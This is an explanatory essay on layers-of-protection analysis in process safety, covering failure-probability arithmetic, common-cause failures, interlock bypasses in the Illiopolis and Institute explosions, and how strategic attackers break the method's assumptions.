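# Layers of protection against hazards that adapt: from process safety to security and AI

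## How does layers-of-protection analysis work, and what does it assume?

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical works and fuel depots. Engineers usually put several barriers between a dangerous process and the people near it, so that no single failure hurts anyone. Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a widely used method for deciding whether a plant has enough of those barriers. An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong and how likely each barrier is to fail when that happens, then multiplies the estimates.

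Engineers developed layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) for hazards that do not respond to the barriers, such as corroded pipes, stuck valves, and operators who misread a gauge. Computer security and the safeguarding of AI systems also rely on stacked barriers, but there the source of harm may be a strategic hazard, meaning a person or system that can learn about the barriers and act on that knowledge. Whether LOPA's arithmetic applies to strategic hazards depends on its assumptions.

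### Terms and pictures

exida's *Bow Ties Part I*, an introduction from a safety consultancy, defines a hazard as, roughly, an operation, activity or material that could cause harm. Petrol in a storage tank is a hazard. An initiating event is the failure or error that starts a sequence leading towards harm, such as a level gauge that sticks while the tank is filling. A protection layer, or barrier, is any device, procedure or feature that can stop the sequence before anyone gets hurt. Each initiating event places a demand on the layers, and a layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when the demand comes. A PFD of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands.

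The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model, by the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and harm occurs when the holes line up. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and writes that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Perneger was writing about medical errors, where the point was to examine the health care system and not the individual. But a model with random holes does not account for a hazard that searches for them.

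The bow-tie diagram is more of a working tool. It shows the "top event", the moment when control of the hazard is lost, in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* puts preventive measures on the left side and recovery measures on the right. In a version from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the top event is a loss of containment, the consequences include a jet fire, and some barriers are labelled with how they decay. LOPA follows one path through such a diagram, from a single cause to a single consequence, and quantifies it.

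### The calculation

Several chemical companies developed layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s as a quicker alternative to full quantitative risk analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, published the LOPA textbook in 2001. Its principal authors were William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of the method's originators. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably since done several million LOPAs.

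The analyst picks a consequence serious enough to matter and one accident scenario that leads to it, then identifies the initiating event and estimates its yearly frequency. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers (IPLs), each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD), multiplies the frequency by all the PFDs, and judges whether the result is low enough or the plant needs another layer. Most of the inputs are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

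Suppose a vessel will burst if the pressure inside climbs too high, and the control loop that holds the pressure steady fails once in ten years. That is close to the lowest failure rate British guidance lets a company claim for an ordinary control loop, which is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. Three layers of protection back up the loop: an operator who responds to a separate alarm, an automatic shutdown that cuts off the feed, and a relief valve.

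| What fails | Figure | How often events get this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | 0.1 per year | once in 10 years |
| Operator's response to the alarm | PFD 0.1 | once in 100 years |
| Automatic shutdown | PFD 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve | PFD 0.01 | once in 1,000,000 years |

The calculation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents per vessel per year, so a company with a thousand such vessels would expect one burst per thousand years.

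The analyst then compares the rate with a target. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, has a table of targets. For an accident that would kill between two and ten people, a rate below once in a million years is "broadly acceptable". A higher rate, up to once in ten thousand years, is tolerable only if the company has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The vessel's rate is exactly on the boundary between these two ranges. But under the guidance, the analyst must also add up the frequencies from every initiating event that could cause the same harm, so one more plausible cause would put the vessel in the higher range.

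The PFDs come partly from handbooks and partly from a simple calculation. A relief valve or shut-off valve is idle nearly all the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the next test. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ and technicians test the device at intervals of T, a fault goes undetected for T/2 on average, so the device is unable to work for a fraction λT/2 of the time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, gives the example of a valve assembly with 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. With a yearly test, λT/2 is about 0.009.

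So a valve's PFD is the share of time it isn't working. This equals the chance that the valve fails on a given demand only if the timing of demands is independent of whether the valve is working.

Multiplying demand frequency by PFD also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. Bridges and Dowell give the example of a layer that has a PFD of 0.01, is tested once a year and faces ten demands a year. Multiplication gives 0.1 accidents per year. The right answer is about 0.02, because the layer breaks only 0.02 times a year and, with demands this frequent, an accident soon follows each break.

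### What counts as a layer

Most plants have many more safeguards than the independent protection layers (IPLs) whose failure probabilities an analyst may multiply together. A safeguard qualifies as an IPL only if it works regardless of what started the event and whether the other layers work. The British guidance and *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, both require at least that a safeguard be effective, independent and auditable.

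A layer is effective if it can stop the accident by itself. It needs a way to detect the danger, determine what to do, and do it in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is not effective on its own because it cannot close a valve. The alarm, a trained operator, and a valve within reach might together count as an effective layer.

Analysts most often overrate candidate layers on independence. If an operator's mistake started the event, that operator's response to an alarm does not count as a layer. If a power cut started it, nothing that runs on that power supply counts. In its simplest form, LOPA requires absolute independence, with no shared sensor, person or valve. The British guidance also allows "sufficient" independence, but then the analyst must study each component's possible failures in detail, which loses much of the simplicity that made LOPA attractive.

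In *Applying Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) to Accelerator Safety Systems Design*, Tao and Murphy describe four interlocks (devices that block an action or force a shutdown when conditions are unsafe) that could stop a stray beam at the SLAC particle accelerator in California. Two of the interlocks used detectors with the same chassis design, and those detectors might plug into the same chassis and send the shut-off request along the same signal path. Tao and Murphy would count the four interlocks as four layers only if engineers built the shared chassis to a higher standard of reliability.

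A layer is auditable if someone can test it periodically and show that it still achieves the PFD assumed in the analysis. Testing a valve is routine, but testing a human response takes drills and records, and most of the companies that Bridges and Dowell deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

CCPS has a longer list of seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Access security covers unauthorised changes to a safeguard, and Primatech's explanation extends it to physical and cyber attacks. The method therefore partly accounts for deliberate interference, but as a condition a safeguard must meet before it enters the calculation. The safeguard's PFD does not reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to defeat.

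For one important class of layer, standards sort PFDs into bands. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that brings a plant to a safe state. Each function that it performs has a safety integrity level, or SIL:

| SIL | PFD | Divides the accident rate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
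| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The automatic shutdown in the worked example, at 0.01, sits on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

### One cause, several failures

The usual way to reach a low PFD is to duplicate equipment. For example, a line can have two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. If each valve has a PFD of 0.01 and they fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 10,000.

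In practice, the layers do not fail independently, because a single cause can disable several components or layers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, divides such a failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. When sand in the flow wears two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe, the sand is the root cause, and the valves' similarity and shared location are the coupling factor. A technician's systematic calibration error can also give every transmitter on a vessel the same wrong setting.

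Engineers model this with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. With two valves of PFD 0.01 and a β of 0.1, the sum goes as follows:

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Separate failures that coincide: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00008. This rises to roughly 0.0001 if technicians test both valves on the same day, because both are then likeliest to be faulty just before the next test.

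The total is about 0.0011. Adding the second valve cuts the probability of failure by a factor of nine, rather than the hundred you would get by simply multiplying the two valves' probabilities, and nearly all of what remains comes from the shared cause. In this simple model, a third identical valve would hardly help, because the shared-cause contribution would still be 0.001. The 61508 Association's slides work through a pair of real valves with almost the same numbers (each about 0.009, β of 10%) and get 0.00105, about nine-tenths of which comes from the shared cause. That pair accounts for about four-fifths of the PFD of the whole shutdown function.

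The value of β therefore matters a great deal, and for years the oil and gas industry took its values largely from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations to see how often failures shared a cause. For shutdown valves, 68 of 279 dangerous hidden failures were part of common-cause events. They suggest β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the previous handbook. The new figures are uncertain because installations differed a great deal, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment. But for all seven equipment groups, the new value is about twice the old one or more.

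Process safety engineers have long known that independence can fail, and they use a number, β, to describe how badly. It accounts for shared causes of failure such as sand, cold, vibration and bad procedures. Analysts estimate β from past failures and treat it as a fixed fraction, so it does not rise when someone studies the plant and works out what the two valves have in common.

### What its originators still complained of in 2026

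Bridges and Dowell have for years criticised how their own method is used, and in 2026 they listed many problems. The first is that analysts pick PFDs from a published list, and nobody then checks that the equipment on site performs that well or maintains it so that it does.

Relief valves are their best example. In several company studies, the valve itself had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. But relief valves often have isolation valves above or below them for maintenance, and in the same studies someone had left one closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag certifying that it was sealed open. The CCPS guidance committee concluded that a relief valve with isolation valves should be given a PFD of 0.1 until the site proves a lower one. With that value, the vessel in the worked example bursts once in 100,000 years instead of once in a million. The standards for shutdown systems similarly count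 only instrument failures and leave out the chance that someone has left the system in bypass. Bridges and colleagues think that, as a result, a system rated SIL 3 can perform at only SIL 1 in the plant.

Breaches of independence are, in their experience, less common and mostly unintentional. Some organisations model one shutdown function with two sensors and two valves as two separate functions, which gives a lower PFD because it ignores the logic unit that both halves share. Others credit the same work crew twice in one scenario. They also give the example of a water pipe in Houston that freezes if its electric heating loses power in freezing weather. Power fails once a year and the weather is freezing for about 2% of the year, so if the two were independent, the pipe would freeze about once in fifty years. But freezing weather also causes power cuts, and if it causes the yearly power failure,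 the pipe freezes every year.

This is consultants' testimony about their clients and isn't based on a sample, but an earlier official review found some of the same things. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel-storage companies had submitted to the British safety regulator after Buncefield. Some handled dependencies between initiating events and layers inconsistently. Some split an initiating event into several parts and treated the parts as independent, which could have made the event look unrealistically rare.

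Bridges and colleagues also think that companies use LOPA far too often. Some of its originators expected it to be used on 1% to 5% of the scenarios found in a hazard study, but some clients now insist on using it for all of them. When the estimated risk comes out too high, analysts are tempted to "cook" it by multiplying in extra probabilities, such as the chance that nobody is standing nearby. All this takes time away from looking for scenarios that no one has thought of, which LOPA cannot find. According to the British guidance, an analyst before Buncefield would probably have assumed that an overflowing petrol tank could at worst cause a fire that killed one person on site, but the overflow there led to a massive explosion.

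Their most damaging criticism is that each factor is uncertain by about ten times in either direction, and that the errors are unlikely to cancel because the same management looks after all the equipment and people. They regard any calculated risk below one in 10,000 per year as "meaningless", since mistakes by the same operations and maintenance staff probably outweigh everything else at that level. As evidence, they say that nuclear licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, while they count eight in about 9,000. That count is rough, because it includes three events that they say never became public and pools Chernobyl with every other commercial reactor. But even with only the five published meltdowns, the rate would be more than five hundred times the prediction.

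The worked example's answer is one hundredth of their cut-off, so they would tell the analyst not to treat it as a forecast and to use the method to compare possible safeguards.

### The four assumptions

Most of these complaints are about bad inputs and careless use, and better data and more discipline would help with them. The multiplication also rests on four assumptions that no amount of care with the inputs will secure:

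1. The frequency of demands does not depend on the safeguards. The pressure control fails once in ten years whether there are three layers behind it or none.
2. A layer's PFD is the same for every demand. The relief valve is stuck 1% of the time, and nothing makes the pressure rise on the days when it is stuck.
3. The layers fail independently, apart from whatever β allows for shared causes. An operator who bypasses an interlock because it keeps stopping production can break this assumption without any wish to do harm.
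4. A failed attempt teaches the hazard nothing. If the relief valve opens and the vessel survives, the next rise in pressure is no likelier to get past it, whereas an attacker who has failed once may come back knowing which layer was responsible.

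## What happens when a plant's own operators disable its safeguards?

Some plant operators switch off devices that would prevent an explosion, even though they work closest to the hazard and have more to lose than almost anyone. They know where the safeguards are and which ones hold up the work. As a hazard, they fall somewhere between a stuck valve and an attacker, because they use what they know to get around safeguards but don't mean any harm.

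### Why and how operators bypass interlocks

One reason operators disable safeguards is the false trip, a shutdown when nothing is wrong, usually because a sensor has failed. A false trip interrupts production and also adds some risk, because the plant then has to start up again, and start-up is dangerous. Bridges and colleagues think that companies install many shutdown functions they don't need, and that the resulting false trips raise the risk of an accident during restart. An operator who has been through several false trips has some reason to expect the next trip to be false too.

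Other bypasses are part of the design. A trip that stops a pump when there is no flow would prevent the pump from starting, so someone has to suspend it for the first few minutes. Technicians also need bypasses to test a sensor without shutting down the plant. Problems arise when people leave the bypass on afterwards, or use it for something else because the schedule is tight.

Most ways of disabling a safeguard are simple. A technician can fit a jumper, a short wire that carries current around a switch so that the circuit behaves as if the switch were closed. In a computerised system, someone can force a signal by replacing the sensor's reading with a fixed value. An operator can also raise the set point at which the trip acts, or silence the alarm.

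### What a bypass does to the numbers

Take a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band, and suppose that operators have bypassed it when 5% of the demands arrive. On those demands it always fails. On the other 95% it fails with its normal probability:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.055

The function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is now eleven times its rated value, which drops it to SIL 1. Better equipment would hardly help, because even a perfect device would have a PFD of 0.05 if operators bypassed it as often.

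| Share of demands that arrive during a bypass | Effective PFD | Band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | edge of SIL 2 |
| 5% | 0.055 | SIL 1 |
| 40% | 0.40 | too weak for any SIL |

If demands come evenly through the year, this function can spend only 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours, in bypass before it leaves its band. Functions with higher ratings lose them more easily. A SIL 3 function with a PFD of 0.0005 drops two levels, to SIL 1, if it spends three and a half days a year in bypass, even if none of its instruments get worse.

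But demands don't come evenly. Suppose start-ups take up 18 days a year, or 5% of the time, and operators bypass the function only during start-up. Temperatures and flows are unsteady then, so perhaps 40% of the year's demands arrive in those 18 days. The effective PFD is then 0.40, and the function cuts the accident rate by a factor of 2.5 instead of 200. The plant's log would show 5% bypass time whether or not demands cluster in start-up. LOPA assumes that a layer's PFD is the same for every demand, but here the layer is absent during start-up, when demands are most frequent.

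### Illiopolis, 2004

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, in reactors full of hot, pressurised vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable. After each batch an operator washed the reactor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the water. An interlock held that valve closed whenever the pressure in the reactor was above 10 psi, so that nobody could drain a reactor in use.

The plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had built in a way to bypass the interlock. If a reaction was running out of control, operators were to connect the reactor to an empty one through the bottom valve. This kept vinyl chloride from escaping through the relief valve, a release Borden would have had to report. Since the pressure would then be high, Borden fitted quick-connect air hoses that let an operator operate the valve directly. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor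 did not have to be there.

On 23 April 2004 an operator washing one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, in the same position in the next group of four. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), he probably found that the valve would not open, thought it was faulty, and used the air hose to bypass the interlock. The pressure inside the reactor was about 70 psi. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded, killing five people, including the operator. Nothing in the plant showed that anyone had bypassed the interlock, so the crew upstairs probably thought equipment had failed. They stayed for up to five minutes trying to bring the pressure down.

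If there had been a bypass log for that interlock, it would have recorded almost no bypass time. The risk depended on how often an operator at the wrong reactor, facing a valve that would not open, would use the hose to override the interlock. An operator had done so about 60 days earlier, also without permission. The mistake that created the demand on the interlock also gave the operator his reason to defeat it, so the demand and the bypass were far from independent.

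The plant's owners had been warned. In 1992 Borden's hazard study recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders, who had known when a bypass was acceptable, and left one shift supervisor for the whole site. Operators on the lower level normally carried no radio, so they had to climb the stairs to check a reactor's status. After the earlier incident, managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a redesign. They met several times but could not agree on a design, and were still discussing it when the reactor exploded.

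LOPA would probably have revealed this weakness. The Board thinks an analyst applying its rules would not have counted the interlock as an independent layer, because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and left no trace. Borden and Formosa had relied on their hazard teams' judgement instead of LOPA.

### Institute, 2008

Operators at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, habitually bypassed the safety interlocks on a vessel called the residue treater. The plant made a pesticide called methomyl, and the treater destroyed leftover methomyl in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as boiler fuel. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before feeding in the waste. The hot solvent diluted the methomyl and broke it down as it arrived. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate and could then decompose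 all at once. To prevent this, the interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature and circulation were right.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature and opened the valve by hand. This had worked on earlier start-ups because the heat of the reaction raised the temperature the rest of the way.

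In August 2008 the crew was restarting the unit after a long shutdown, with a new vessel and an unfamiliar control system. Management had set no deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running down. This time the operators skipped the solvent and the heating and fed waste into a nearly empty vessel. The temperature interlock was bypassed, as usual, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. Because of faults upstream, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the normal amount. When the crew started the circulation pump that evening, the liquid was at 60 to 65 °C. Just over four hours later the vessel exploded, killing two employees whom the control room had sent to find out why the pressure was rising. Debris hit the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, but the tank was undamaged.

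The relief system should have been the next layer. Its designers assumed the interlocks would be active, so they sized it for a vessel with less than 2% methomyl, but this one held about 40%. An analyst who multiplied the interlock's PFD by the relief system's would have wrongly counted them as two independent layers, because the bypass defeated both.

Bayer's new control system did protect the interlocks with a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-up so that operators could bypass safety systems they found troublesome. On the same restart, operators used an open login to bypass a high-level trip that kept stopping the centrifuges. They thought an electrical fault was causing the trips, but the level really was high because the methomyl had stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. That dissolved methomyl later blew up the residue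 treater. At both plants, people mistook a working safeguard for a broken one.

Bayer concluded in a 2005 hazard study that the vessel needed no further protection, because it assumed the interlocks would be on. Operators could have corrected that assumption, but most of those assigned to the study attended for only a few hours each. After an explosion in the same unit killed a worker in 1993, investigators had told the previous owner to revise its procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up.

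Such cases have continued. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) listed "Safety Interlock Disabling" among the safety issues in its report on the chemical maker Kuraray America.

### Drift and normalisation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Jens Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known account of how sensible people end up in this position. Rasmussen describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the workload is more than people will accept, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers try to avoid financial failure and workers try to avoid excessive effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary through many small experiments in doing the job more easily. Safety campaigns push back, but the pressures to save money and effort are constant.

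Rasmussen thinks that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident", rather than from the coincidence of independent failures that multiplying PFDs would suggest. He also concludes that finding a broken rule after an accident explains little, because workers practically never follow rules to the letter (civil servants can go on strike by doing so) and a broken rule is therefore always easy to find.

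The habit of bypassing the interlock at Institute fits the idea of drift well. The heater fell a few degrees short of the required temperature, bypassing the interlock was less trouble than getting the heater fixed, and each successful start-up made the next bypass easier. But the last step was a large one, from 5 or 10 degrees short to about 70 degrees short with no solvent in the vessel, and nobody could tell investigators who had decided to take it. Drift explains why the interlock was off, but most of what else went wrong came from the chaotic restart.

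Rasmussen's account fits the Illiopolis operator less well. He probably believed that the reactor held only wash water. He was not edging towards a safety boundary to save effort. The account works better for the people above him. Borden wanted to avoid a reportable release, Formosa wanted a smaller staff, and none of them could see how their decisions would combine. One weakness of the model is that nobody can see the safety boundary in advance, so almost any organisation that has had an accident can look as if it had drifted towards it.

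In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a more specific mechanism, the normalisation of deviance. NASA's engineers knew for years that hot gas was eroding the O-ring seals in the space shuttle's boosters, and later that foam was striking the shuttle in flight. Each time the shuttle came back, engineers reviewed the damage, judged it acceptable and reported that up the hierarchy, until flying with the flaw became normal. A seal failure then destroyed *Challenger* in 1986, and a foam strike destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. Vaughan stresses that nobody was hiding anything and that staff were convinced they had followed all the rules.

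Institute only partly fits Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, although it fits the looser use of the phrase for any bad habit that nobody stops. The operators came to treat the bypass as normal because nothing had gone wrong, but they were breaking written rules, and no review ever approved it. The hazard team did not know about the bypass, and the Board found that management didn't either, although the supervisors who left their logins open must have had some idea. The February incident at Illiopolis does not fit Vaughan's idea, because managers called it unacceptable and ordered a fix, although they then failed to deliver it. They came closer to her pattern when they dismissed a 2003 accident at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant, where an operator had also drained the wrong reactor. They decided that it did not apply to them because Baton Rouge had no interlock on the valve.

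### Remedies, and whether they work

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. The American version, quoted in the Board's Bayer report, requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches. CCPS guidance adds a formal policy, a check that the bypass method is appropriate, monitoring of the process while the interlock is off, a time limit, and notice to everyone affected. After the explosion at Illiopolis, Formosa's other PVC plants began requiring a manager's signature on a written permit for a bypass, a named alternative safeguard, and a new review every 24 hours.

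If the 18 days of bypass in the earlier example came from a single bypass that someone forgot to remove, a 24-hour limit would reduce the effective PFD from 0.055 to about 0.008, back within SIL 2. The limit would help much less with a bypass during start-up, when one day may contain a large share of the year's demands, so protection then has to come from the alternative safeguard.

The evidence that such controls work is thin, and some of it is discouraging. The Board thinks that a permit policy like Formosa's, with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths at Illiopolis, but that is a judgement about one accident. The password at Institute failed because the supervisors meant to guard it wanted the plant to start. At Formosa's Delaware City plant, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks, with one key held by the cleaning operator and the other by the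 control room operator. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required, because someone always had to stay in the control room. The cleaning operator, now holding both keys, went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

Hardware that makes the bypass unnecessary looks more promising. Because workers sometimes leave the isolation valve under a relief valve closed, Bridges and colleagues recommend fitting two relief valves with a three-way valve between them, so that one path is always open, even while workers switch from one relief valve to the other.

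Voting sensors similarly reduce false trips. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in ten years. If a second is added and either one can trip the plant, a missed danger becomes less likely, but false trips double, which gives operators more reason to bypass the system. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, one false reading doesn't stop the plant, and a real trip can still happen when one sensor is dead. If technicians replace a faulty sensor within three days, two independent false readings will coincide about once in 2,000 years. Shared causes reduce this benefit, as they do for valves. If a tenth of the false readings come from something that affects all three sensors, the plant gets a false trip about once a century, a tenth as often as with one sensor.

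At Institute, the temperature reading was right and the heater was too weak, so voting sensors would not have helped. A stronger heater would have removed the reason for the operators' habit of bypassing the safeguard, but Bayer's hazard team apparently never learned of the problem. The Board therefore recommended that the company's risk analyses consider, for every scenario, whether someone might deliberately bypass the safeguards. These analyses depend on people reporting what they do. Bridges and colleagues count any layer found in a failed state as a near miss. They think companies should get 20 to 100 near-miss reports for each accident that causes a loss, and they put the actual figure at about two.

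### How operators resemble attackers

Operators who disable safeguards break some of the same assumptions that an attacker would. They respond to safeguards, so adding one can change what they do. Rasmussen often found that people adapted to a safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. Operators also learn, and a bypass that worked once is easier to use again. They can also use one open login to disable several interlocks that look independent on paper.

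Operators bypass whichever safeguard is in their way, which may not be the one that matters most. An attacker would pick the safeguard whose loss does the most damage and look for the worst moment to remove it. Operators also bypass interlocks at dangerous moments, because interlocks are most annoying during start-up, but they don't choose those moments for the danger. They usually stop once someone fixes the problem that led to the bypass or explains what the interlock is for, whereas the same explanation would help an attacker choose a target.

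A plant can therefore measure bypassing. It can log bypasses, ask operators about the ones that leave no trace, and include the result in the probability of failure on demand (PFD) it uses to calculate risk. The figure holds only while the reasons for bypassing stay the same, so a plant that cuts its staff or raises its output has to measure again.

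## Why does the probability of an attack depend on the defence?

A plant can't measure a rate of deliberate attacks and then rely on it, as it can with operators' bypassing of interlocks. Attackers take the defences into account when they decide whether, where, when and how hard to attack. This breaks LOPA's assumption that the frequency of demands doesn't depend on the safeguards.

Analysts of terrorism have nevertheless used a formula with the same structure as LOPA's:

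risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm that a successful attack does. Risk is the product of the three. If a fuel depot has a 1% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $500 million, the risk is $1 million a year. Threat replaces the initiating frequency in LOPA, and vulnerability replaces the combined PFD of the layers. The US Department of Homeland Security based much of its risk analysis on this formula, and assessments of chemical plants used the same three factors.

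Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the formula's three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, that it ignores correlations between them, and that the risks calculated for separate targets don't add up to a total. A ranking of risks also doesn't tell the defender how to spend a budget, since the site with the highest risk may be one where spending reduces risk only slightly. A safety engineer would recognise most of these problems, but Cox also objects to assigning a probability to an attacker's choice at all, instead of modelling how the attacker pursues a goal with the information available. Cox prefers two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm.

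### Attackers who wait, and attackers who read the analysis

In an example from Brown and Cox (2011), *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker carries out the third, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two are probably too difficult. Because the attacker knew the ranking, the two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero.

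A different attacker has no idea which attack would work and picks the one that the experts rank as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts might have produced the same ranking for both attackers, so its accuracy depends on how the attacker uses it.

Both examples depend on the attacker having seen the analysis, which a defender can try to keep secret. Brown and Cox's patient attacker only has to watch the site. Suppose the chance of a successful attack changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who attacks on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits until the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. Waiting until it is at least 99% raises the success rate to 99.5% and the average wait to a hundred days.

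So the analyst can't give the site a single vulnerability without knowing how patient the attacker is. Similarly, the relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 has a PFD of 1 against someone who can tell when it is stuck and raises the pressure only then. Cox's point about correlations matters for the same reason. A second site where an attack always has a 60% chance of success looks more vulnerable than the first, where the average is 50%, but a patient attacker is far more likely to succeed at the first.

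### The two-target example

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis. The attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. They also know that either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so he picks plan B.

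An analyst who takes these odds as they stand will conclude that the attacker must choose B, and that the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and then the attacker carries out B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and then the attacker falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. The lives saved are:

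- Defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- Splitting the defence: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

Splitting the budget saves 36,000 more lives on average, although B is still the more likely target. The probability of an attack on A has risen from zero to 40% because of something the attacker can learn, even though the defender's knowledge of the two targets has not changed. If the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work, there is a 30% chance of an attack on A, a 42% chance of an attack on B and a 28% chance of no attack.

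The same arithmetic gives the expected deaths for each defence:

| Defence | Attacker can't do research | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| A only | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox's numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. The chance of a successful attack is 72% in both research cases, against 60% with no research. They reason that only an attacker who can research both plans will sometimes give up, but the attacks this prevents would have failed anyway.

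An attacker's research matters only if it can change which plan the attacker chooses. If research could only refine plan B's chance of success to either 40% or 80%, and plan A's to either 25% or 35%, B would be the better plan whatever the attacker found. The defender should then protect B alone. A defender therefore doesn't need to know everything an attacker might learn.

A long record of past attacks may not help either. Brown and Cox invent one for two types of attack, in which some of the attackers are much better trained than others:

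| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For each group, type B is nearly twice as likely to succeed as type A. But the defender can't tell the two groups apart and sees only the bottom row. Type A looks four times as likely to succeed there, only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender made type A impossible and everyone switched to type B with the same success rates as before, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%. Valve failure data don't have this problem, because no one chooses where a valve fails.

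### Where to spend the money

A defender should divide a budget differently against chance than against a strategist. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both problems for the case where each unit of spending at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate spending on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategist is to spread spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

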